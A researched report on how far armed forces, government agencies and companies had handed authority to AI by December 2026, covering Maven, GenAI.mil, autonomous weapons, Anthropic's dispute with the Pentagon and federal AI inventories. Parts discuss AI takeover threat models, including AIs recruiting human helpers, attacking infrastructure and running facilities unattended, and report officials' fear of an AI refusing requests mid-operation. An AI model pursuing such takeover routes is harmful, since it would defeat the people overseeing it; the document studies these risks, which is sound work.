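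Researchers can test physical effects too. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, wrecked a large diesel generator using only remote commands. Governments could run a similar trial in which AI agents attack a real but isolated substation or waterworks with a normal crew on duty. It would be useful to measure how long the crew took to restore service and how much equipment it had to replace. Simulations that test whether a plan looks workable, like the Frenos test, don't measure either.

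Police records may be the best evidence of whether AIs can recruit human helpers. If investigators began to find AIs paying couriers or arsonists without anyone's instructions, the argument about recruitment would no longer rest on analogies with spies and crime bosses. So far, the known organisers of such crimes have been people.

The best measure of an AI's self-sufficiency is how long a power station, a data centre and a chip factory could all keep working with nobody on site. Robot sales are a poor measure, because a million machines that each need a technician would make an AI more dependent on people. If companies reported that unattended running times had grown from days to months, RAND's fourth requirement would be much closer to being met, whether or not an AI had broken into any computer system.

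If the defenders did well, that would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who are writing about an AI far more capable than any that testers could put in the sealed network. Steckler could equally say that a successful attack on one substation is nothing like defeating an army. Still, repeating the trials with each new generation of models would show how quickly the defenders' advantage was shrinking, and whether engineers working by hand could still make up for it.

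## How much authority armed forces have given AI

The AI agents that broke into computers in 2026 had no way to use physical force. An army could give AI that ability by connecting it to weapons and letting it decide when to fire. By December 2026, armed forces were using AI widely, but nearly all of it advised people or prepared work for them to approve. Most weapons that could attack without anyone's approval ran on older, much simpler software.

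### Chatbots for three million people

In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's roughly three million soldiers and civilian staff. It started with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

GenAI.mil gained users quickly. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports 1.1 million users in the early months, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports 1.7 million by July. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives the latest figure, from September. The earlier totals count everyone who had ever logged in, so two million users in a single week suggests that many staff now use the site regularly. ChatGPT's arrival may have contributed to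 the growth.

Most armed forces use AI for office work. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the Pentagon intends ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and has cleared it only for unclassified information. BGR found that early users liked GenAI.mil for memos, slides and award recommendations, but that some doubted it would ever do much more. Pentagon officials also use AI to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026) in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. An AI that drafts a report has only the lowest level of authority, because somebody can correct the draft before sending it. But Congress uses these reports to supervise the Pentagon and catch its errors, so an error that staff overlooked would mislead Congress.

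Staff can also build their own AI agents on GenAI.mil, and by July they had made more than 100,000. The total is a poor measure of authority, because an agent that tidies up travel claims counts the same as one that orders ammunition. It would be more useful to know how many can change a database or spend money, and how many need someone's approval first.

Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents on the paperwork for an "authority to operate", the security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said AI could do compliance tasks that now require people to type out enormous documents. If reviewers came to rely on AI-written documents without checking them, AI would influence which other software the military trusts.

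Hegseth's "AI-first" memorandum of January 2026 says its goal "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows", as quoted in Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. So far, GenAI.mil has mostly just added AI to existing workflows. People produce the same memos, slides and reports as before, but faster.

### How Maven proposes a strike

The Pentagon's Project Maven deals with targets, so its mistakes can kill people. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works.

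Computer-vision models search satellite pictures and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a labelled yellow box. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select a target and ask which aircraft or other weapons could hit it. The software ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, sends the order from the same screen and watches the result. Stanley said this used to take eight or nine systems, and staff moved information between them by hand.

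Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. Users can ask them questions in ordinary English, and the models look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what to do next.

According to CSIS, a person makes every important decision. Maven therefore mostly gives advice, and it acts only when it passes on an order that someone has approved. The value of that approval depends on how long people have to think. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best American targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people.

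Suppose that 20 people work in two shifts of 12 hours, so that ten are always on duty, and that they have to review 1,000 targets in a day. Each target gets

10 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

of one person's time. With 5,000 targets it would get less than three minutes. A headquarters at war would probably have more staff, but it would also have other things to do.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, met an army targeter who was sceptical of the software at first. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes him later clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had picked each target. This is one man's experience, but outsiders could tell whether it was typical if the Pentagon published how often its staff reject Maven's suggestions. The strike on the school in Minab, which began with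 an outdated record, shows what can happen when nobody rejects a bad suggestion.

Until October 2026, only some Marine Corps units could use Maven, and only on a secret network. A new licence then opened it to every unit, including reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer, and the Corps had already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. A Pentagon official said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Retiring those systems saves money, but staff can no longer fall back on them if Maven fails.

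### Where "5,000 targets a day" comes from

Many accounts of Maven say that it raised the number of targets the military can handle from under 100 a day to 5,000. The estimate comes from Manson's book *Project Maven*, which cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the agency that analyses satellite imagery and runs Maven's computer vision. The official said that computer vision had raised the figure to 1,000 a day and that language models had multiplied it by five.

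Steckler and CSIS both attribute the claim to an official at that agency, and GZERO Media repeats it from Manson. War on the Rocks attributes the 5,000 figure to Project Maven itself and compares it with the 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days of the Iran war. These sources all appear to repeat one official's estimate, and that official's agency built part of the system.

The figure also measures how many targets staff can process, which is different from how many they attack. In Iran the average was

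13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 340 strikes a day,

about a fifteenth of the claimed capacity. Even the first day's 1,000 or so, the most that the Pentagon has described, came to only a fifth of it.

AI may not explain that pace either. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson herself said that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". A large air force with months to prepare can strike many places at once. The United States and its allies launched about 1,700 air sorties against Iraq on 21 March 2003, roughly 500 of them with cruise missiles, 14 years before Maven existed.

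If Maven really can process 5,000 targets a day, then aircraft, ammunition and approvals now limit the bombing more than analysis does. Commanders with far more targets than bombs could discard the doubtful ones, making attacks more careful, or they could treat a long list as a reason to keep bombing. Steckler thinks the faster strikes in Iran have brought neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights.

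The US military tried Maven early on in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that the system had reduced harm to civilians there, and that harm rose in the same period. The rise may have had another cause, since President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017. The Pentagon has often argued that better information would protect civilians, but in Somalia it evidently wasn't enough.

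### Claude in the Iran war, and the argument over its limits

Maven's language features ran on Claude during the Iran war because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said he couldn't simply switch on other models because connecting them to protected systems takes a lot of work.

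Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon let it forbid the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When they renegotiated in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. American forces in Iran kept using Claude after the talks failed.

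The Pentagon relied on two laws for the designation, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the designation under one law was unlawful, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by making an example of Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump.

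According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law Lin ruled on requires a bad motive, which neither court thought Anthropic had. The appeals court held that the other law requires only a reasonable fear of risk. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but looked at "what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malice.

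Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, though the ruling doesn't bind other agencies.

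By September the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two limits in the public dispute.

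The case gives a rough measure of dependence, since the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace a single supplier during a war. Some units managed it faster, and the Marine Corps had already decided in March to use Maven without Claude, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Maven also worked before it had any language model, though at about a fifth of the speed if the anonymous official is right.

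The case also shows that officials already fear an AI refusing their requests mid-operation, which gives them a reason to keep important decisions with people. But the Pentagon responded by looking for models with fewer built-in refusals, which would also be more willing to carry out an unlawful order. OpenAI still sets limits much like Anthropic's. Besides the ban on directing autonomous weapons, its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

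### Weapons that already choose their targets

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. By that definition, autonomous weapons are decades old. American warships have carried Phalanx guns since 1980. In automatic mode, a Phalanx detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it. Patriot air-defence batteries can work in much the same way.

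Reliance on automation in the Patriot missile system has contributed to friendly-fire deaths. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, has even more authority. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. The Harpy circles until it picks up a radar signal, then dives into the source. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but nobody approves the particular radar. Transformer wrote in March 2026 that people were still involved at some point in every attack, but that point could be as early as the launch.

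None of these weapons needs modern AI, and none can take on a new task. A Phalanx can fire without human approval, but only at fast objects near its ship. Armed forces were willing to give such machines a lot of authority because the job was narrow and people were too slow to do it.

### What drones do without a pilot in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine puts far more pressure on both armies to automate. Each country makes millions of drones a year, and Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day. Steckler, who interviewed people with experience at the front, found that most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target.

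AI can guide a drone over the last stretch to its target. The pilot picks the target, and if the link to the pilot breaks, the drone continues towards it alone. One Ukrainian company sells the equipment for $300 a drone. A CSIS report from March 2025 estimated that 10 to 20 percent of drones reach their targets without AI navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. Other software recognises military vehicles or navigates without satellite signals.

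A single attack can thus involve two levels of authority. A person chooses the target, but for the last few seconds nobody can call the drone back, even if a child runs into the road. An artillery shell can't be called back either, but unlike the drone, it can't follow a moving vehicle.

Both armies also avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control. Many of their drones now trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Fewer units would put up with miles of cable if autonomy were already reliable and cheap. Steckler says it isn't, because the best object-recognition software that runs on small computers performs about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions, and both armies use inflatable decoys, smoke and heat-masking covers to fool it. Swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves, still need at least one pilot, and the chief executive of a Ukrainian autonomy company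 called talk of them "overstated" in January 2026.

In August 2026 Steckler concluded that every unmanned system in the war in Ukraine still needed a human pilot, and in many cases a whole crew. One possible exception is Russia's V2U drone, which Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 could search for and select targets by itself. The service based this partly on captured hardware, which is better evidence of what the drone might be able to do than of how Russian units use it. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu drones in Libya had software for attacking without a link to their operators, but the panel didn't establish that anyone had died in such an attack.

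### Israel, China and NATO

Israel has used software to generate targets for longer than most countries. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that the military had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 in one day, half of which the military attacked. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published six intelligence officers' accounts of a program called Lavender. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources.

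On either account, a person approved each attack. But if the officers are right, the approval was close to a formality, and the software in effect chose who died. Israel's experience would then show that an army can give up a decision without changing its rules about who makes it.

China is harder to assess because its armed forces publish little about operations. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They found that many newer private firms and universities were winning work alongside state-owned arms makers. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the state-owned company Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and could drive itself on combat-support missions.

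These sources show that China is buying AI for its military, but they don't show who gives the order to fire. An earlier Georgetown study of Chinese military journals found that experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust AI, much as Americans do. Officers in both countries may believe the other side has fewer doubts.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for the headquarters that runs its operations. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, NATO planned to start using it within 30 days. NATO said the purchase took six months, one of the fastest in its history. An alliance of 32 countries can evidently adopt software quickly when a member has already tested it. NATO uses Maven to combine intelligence and help commanders plan, so its role is again advisory.

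The table sorts the main examples. The last column shows what each system decides, because a machine can have a high level of authority over something very limited.

| Level of authority | Examples by December 2026 | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | GenAI.mil; Maven's detections; NATO's Maven; Israel's target lists | What to put in front of a person |
| Acts after a person approves | Maven sending a strike order; a drone following the target its pilot picked | How to carry out the choice |
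| Acts unless a person intervenes | Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries in automatic mode | Whether an approaching object is a threat |
| Acts with no person able to intervene in time | A Harpy after launch; a drone that has lost its link | Which radar to hit, or how to reach a chosen target |

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States intends to buy many more weapons that could be given a lot of authority. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star commander. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy equipment and develop its own staff somewhat like the Army or Navy. Retired Australian general Mick Ryan notes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Ukraine and Russia had already set up separate drone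 organisations.

The command is still only a plan. Hegseth wants it running by 1 October 2027, and according to DefenseScoop an internal memo of 30 November 2026 kept that date. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command without new legislation, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander and Congress might have to approve its special budget powers. A Senate committee has proposed something similar with more limited powers to buy equipment.

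Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that on 1 October Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered the Army to set up the command and to prioritise buying autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028. Telle also told planners to work out how such machines would fit into at least six types of unit, including armour and aviation.

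These powers concern money, training and organisation, not who approves an attack. Both remotely driven guns and guns that pick their own targets count as robots. But the plans could change the facts that Steckler's other work, *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, relies on. It argued that an AI would struggle to capture American weapons because most are guarded, offline and operated by people. If the Army did replace many crews, fewer human operators would stand in an AI's way, even if officers still approved every shot.

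### Why the change has been slow

Steckler's Carnegie study lists eight kinds of obstacle, including immature technology, a cautious military culture, weak industry and the difficulty of connecting new systems to old ones. In his simplest example, the Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and took twelve years to settle on one, even though the change involved only exercises.

The Replicator programme fell short despite its funding and urgency. In 2023 the Biden administration promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds, and most were a $100,000 model that had struggled in Ukraine, where comparable drones often cost less than $1,000. The Pentagon had let a committee of the armed services choose the drones, and two offices shared responsibility for the main drone. American manufacturers are also expensive, partly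 because the law bars them from using Chinese parts.

Some projects have moved faster. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. That suggests the military can buy and field a simple weapon from a small supplier quickly during a war.

Spending on AI is small too, at roughly 1 percent of the defence budget by Scharre's estimate. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a related battle-management system, out of a total request of $1.5 trillion, which is

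2.3 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 0.15 percent.

A small AI budget is good evidence that the Army still consists mainly of people and ordinary machines. It is weaker evidence about how much authority AI has, because software costs little compared with ships. A single program could choose targets for a fleet of bombers at a tiny fraction of the bombers' cost.

War on the Rocks adds that even after the rules that blocked AI are removed, adoption could stay limited to a few enthusiastic offices without better policy, training and computing. Although GenAI.mil has two million weekly users, they mostly use it for paperwork, and the prediction may well be right about harder tasks.

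Steckler's own career is a reason not to rely too much on inertia as a safeguard. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. Some units thought it so useless that they left it behind when they went to war, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025 and praised his squadron for its commitment. The habits that make an institution slow to hand authority to AI could also make it slow to take that authority back.

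Steckler also thinks that a total war with a country such as China would remove most of the obstacles, though not the shortage of factories. Ukraine's leaders distrusted small drones until the country began losing territory. So the slow pace of recent years is a good guide to peacetime and limited wars, but it doesn't show what generals would do if they were losing.

### Rules that don't exist yet

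No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

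These talks work by consensus, so one government can block the result. Agreeing on definitions will also be difficult. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. Few generals would want such a weapon, so banning it would affect almost nothing in the table. A rule that a person must approve each target would restrict far more, so it would be harder to negotiate.

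Even a strict treaty would cover weapons but not the software that advises the people using them. Armed forces could use Lavender, Maven and the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship while complying with a rule that a human must give the order.

### What would show a handover

The number of military personnel who use AI is poor evidence of how much authority the armed forces have given it. Another million GenAI.mil users would produce more memos without giving any machine the authority to fire. Contracts for robots, which Khursheed and Turner rely on, are better evidence, but an army can buy thousands of robots and still have a person control each one.

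The clearest sign would be an army letting AI attack a wide range of targets, far from any ship or base the AI was defending, unless a person stopped it. That would move ordinary offensive operations from the second level to the third. The order would probably be secret, but the army would struggle to hide its effects. Targeting teams would shrink while strikes increased, until the teams could not plausibly have reviewed every strike. Drone units would stop training one pilot for every drone. Investigators of a mistaken attack would find that no officer had chosen the target.

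It would also matter whether the army could stop using the AI. The Pentagon could test that now by running a large exercise with Maven switched off and timing how long its staff took to plan the same strikes. If they needed only a few hours, Maven would still be a tool. If they no longer had the people, records or practice to do it at all, the military would depend on the software, even with an officer approving every strike.

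## How much authority civilian agencies and companies have given AI

Gradual disempowerment would happen mostly in civilian agencies and companies, which pay benefits, collect taxes and keep the electricity on. By December 2026, most of the AI they used drafted text, gathered evidence or sorted cases for a person who made the decision. Software that acted without human approval was usually older and did one narrow job, much as in the armed forces. The companies that build AI had given it much more authority than their customers had.

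### What the American inventories count

American federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the lists for 2025, 69 percent more than the year before. Some of that growth comes from broader reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 because it began reporting research projects, and NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the rise. Among projects with a reported status, nearly 60 percent were pilots or not yet in service.

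The lists don't show how much any of these systems is allowed to do. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects them, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out every question that agencies may have to answer. The lists give each system's purpose, supplier and outputs and, for the riskiest systems, whether there is a fail-safe and whether people can appeal. None of the questions covers whether a system can act before a person approves.

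The nearest substitute is the label "high-impact", for AI that forms the principal basis of a decision with serious effects on people. Agencies gave it to 445 uses, about 12 percent of the total. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the lists for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, added that AI usually informs a human, which makes it hard to tell whether it is the principal basis for a decision. An agency can therefore avoid the label by putting a person at the end of the process, however little that person does. Brookings found 32 uses that lost the equivalent label between 2024 and 2025, including software that sorts threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo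 attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the label too.

Some of the systems with the most authority may barely appear in the lists. OMB lets agencies report twenty common uses collectively, from drafting documents to "managing or implementing security controls". Security software often cuts a suspicious computer off from the network without waiting for human approval. According to Government Executive (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) separately listed one such tool, which has "Automated Enforcement" in its name, and labelled it high-impact. Another agency that judged the same tool less risky would only have to tick a box. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit lists.

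### Who decides a benefit claim

The VA uses a tool called Automated Decision Support to retrieve the records needed to decide disabled veterans' compensation claims. The department's inventory describes the tool as "not intended to replace trained claims processors", according to Government Executive. The average claim took 141 days in January 2025 and 81 days by spring 2026. At a congressional hearing in July, a VA official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reported.

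That puts the tool at the advisory level, and there is no reason to doubt the official. But an examiner who relies on software to collect the evidence can't easily notice a record that it missed. The department has also lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, and GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), testimony by Congress's audit office, recalls earlier gaps in how the VA managed its examiners' training. According to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), the VA reported getting 94 percent of individual issues right but only 83 percent of whole claims. The two figures fit together if a typical claim contains three issues and the errors are independent, since

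0.94³ ≈ 0.83.

About one claim in six would then contain a mistake. The figures don't separate mistakes that began with the software from those examiners made on their own.

At Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, software decides what people look at. It receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators. If they divided 4.5 million claims equally, each would have

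4,500,000 ÷ 500 = 9,000 claims a day,

or about three seconds per claim in an eight-hour day. About 250 models therefore scan the claims for suspicious patterns. Investigators and lawyers decide what to do about the riskiest cases, but the models largely determine which claims no investigator ever sees. Jeneen Iwugo, who runs the unit, said she could achieve more with AI "the longer leash I get".

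Medicare is also testing AI that can delay treatment. In a pilot called WISeR, doctors in six states must seek approval before performing certain procedures. Private contractors use AI to review the requests and issue an initial decision, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Requiring review only for refusals is sensible, because a wrong refusal may prevent a patient from having an operation, while a wrong approval costs Medicare money.

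The contractors' pay makes the clinician's review harder to trust. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that a contractor can earn a share of the savings when it refuses a request that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. This gives the company a reason to prefer reviewers who quickly agree with the AI. CMS tries to offset that by auditing decisions, cutting payments for inaccurate ones and taking the money back after a successful appeal. Appeals help only the patients who make them, so protection for other patients depends heavily on how many cases the auditors review.

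The federal government now penalises states that make too many food stamp payment errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to find mistakes in applications before benefits go out. The penalty for human mistakes seems to have led them to skip the trials on less important work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

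### A million hours and an "untenable" reviewer

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies and manages buildings for the rest of the government, wants to free a million hours of staff time over fiscal 2026 and 2027 together, according to its *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026). The total includes work that GSA abolishes or simplifies as well as work it automates. Some accounts, including Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, instead describe this as a plan to automate a million hours a year.

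By June 2026 officials put the time saved by automation at about 400,000 hours, as Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026) reports. They credited another 500,000 to employees who pointed out tasks that made no sense. A full-time federal post is 2,080 hours a year, so the automated part comes to

400,000 ÷ 2,080 ≈ 190 years of one person's work.

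That is small compared with GSA's staff losses, which Savage Minds estimates at nearly 40 percent since October 2024. Deputy Administrator Michael Lynch said in April that the aim was to "not replace people", but also that it would help with the agency's workforce challenges, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). Automation is supposed to cover some of the work once done by staff who had already left.

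GSA's model for this is its finance office, which shrank from 450 staff to 343 between 2018 and 2020 under a hiring freeze. The office built more than 20 small programs to do repetitive computer tasks, dropped reports that nobody needed, and ended second reviews that had found no discrepancies. It then paid its bills more promptly. These changes look like good management, but the same reasoning would justify removing a person who checks an AI that is nearly always right. And if the programs failed, the office would have 107 fewer people to do the work by hand.

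At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that he wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. Agents would go from needing a person's approval before they act to acting unless someone steps in. Rojas attached conditions, including minimal privileges for each agent, continuous monitoring and a well-protected network. He was giving his own view on a panel, where an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop.

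In November, Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, said that employees at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, had AI chat models but no agents, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. One agent product that the General Services Administration has arranged for agencies to buy sends every result to a human reviewer, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies*.

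Members of the public may start using AI agents to deal with government before agencies adopt their own. Gleason used her own agent to chase a tax refund from the city of Washington. The agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, uploaded one and followed up by phone. Gleason pointed out that an agent with someone's login can do everything that person can do, even if the person only wants help with one form. Government offices will increasingly deal with agents like this whether or not they install any themselves.

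### Rules in other countries

Since 2017, Germany's administrative procedure law has allowed authorities to issue fully automated decisions only if another law permits them and the official would have had no discretion. Tax offices use this power for straightforward returns, and a taxpayer who disagrees can object afterwards. Most of these systems are ordinary software applying fixed rules, but they have more authority than most of the generative AI in American agencies.

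In Estonia, when parents register a birth, the state's systems work out which family benefits they can have and send them an offer to confirm. Savage Minds says the country also has AI-assisted judges for small claims, but in 2022 the Estonian justice ministry publicly denied that it was developing an AI judge to replace human ones. In 2025, Albania's prime minister presented Diella as a virtual minister for tackling corruption, but a technology specialist quoted by Savage Minds called it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system".

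Chinese courts use AI to sort evidence, draft documents and recommend outcomes based on similar cases. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told them that AI may assist judges but never decide in their place. The software is therefore officially advisory, but judges may feel more need to justify departing from its recommendations than following them.

Even a simple program without AI can do a lot of damage if it has enough authority, as happened in Australia. The country's welfare agency matched tax records against benefit payments, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and demanded repayment from people whose actual earnings had varied. More than 400,000 people received unlawful debts before the government abandoned the method in 2019. The agency had stopped having staff check each case and left people to prove the demands wrong.

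### What the business surveys measure

The usual evidence for how far companies have adopted AI comes from three surveys. Fortune reported the Census Bureau's figure in December 2026, Gallup published its own in November, and McKinsey published its in August.

| Survey | Who answers | Result | What a higher figure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses | About a quarter use AI | More firms use it for something |
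| Gallup | US employees | 16% use AI at work daily, 53% at least a few times a year | More people use it, or use it more often |
| McKinsey | Companies | 37% report some effect on operating profit | More firms think it has changed their earnings |

The Census Bureau, Gallup and McKinsey surveys don't measure how much authority companies have given AI. For example, every clerk at one haulage firm might polish emails with a chatbot all day, while another firm has a single AI agent that books lorries and pays drivers overnight, and its clerks never use it. The Census Bureau would count both firms as users, Gallup would find daily users only at the first, and McKinsey might hear about higher profits from either. But the second firm has given AI far more authority, because its agent could pay out money by mistake before anyone notices.

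The Census Bureau's share also gives a bakery and a national bank equal weight. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's 37 percent hasn't changed since its previous survey, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. But profit is a poor guide to dependence, because a company could spend as much on an AI as it saves in wages and still be unable to operate without it.

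### Software that pays, orders and switches by itself

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which sectors were most vulnerable to AI risks. For most risks, the experts named information, finance and national security. There seems to be no official count, in any sector, of AI agents that can make payments, buy things or change records without approval, but individual cases show what kinds of authority companies have given software.

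Banks have let software refuse card payments for decades, because shoppers can't wait at the till for an analyst to review each one. Trading firms also let software place orders, because share trading is even faster. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Staff were present the whole time but didn't find the fault soon enough. Knight survived only because investors rescued it, and a rival soon bought it.

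In electricity, software adjusts power stations every few seconds to match demand, and protective equipment disconnects a faulty line faster than a person could react. These systems mostly follow formulas that engineers can inspect. Google went further, giving AI control of cooling in its data centres in stages. In 2016 it used AI from DeepMind to recommend cooling settings, which operators then applied. The operators found this laborious, so by 2018 the AI was setting the cooling directly. A separate control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. Google reported energy savings of around 30 percent.

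In the 2010s, Amazon moved much of its forecasting and stock ordering from retail managers to software in a project called "hands off the wheel". The managers took other jobs or left.

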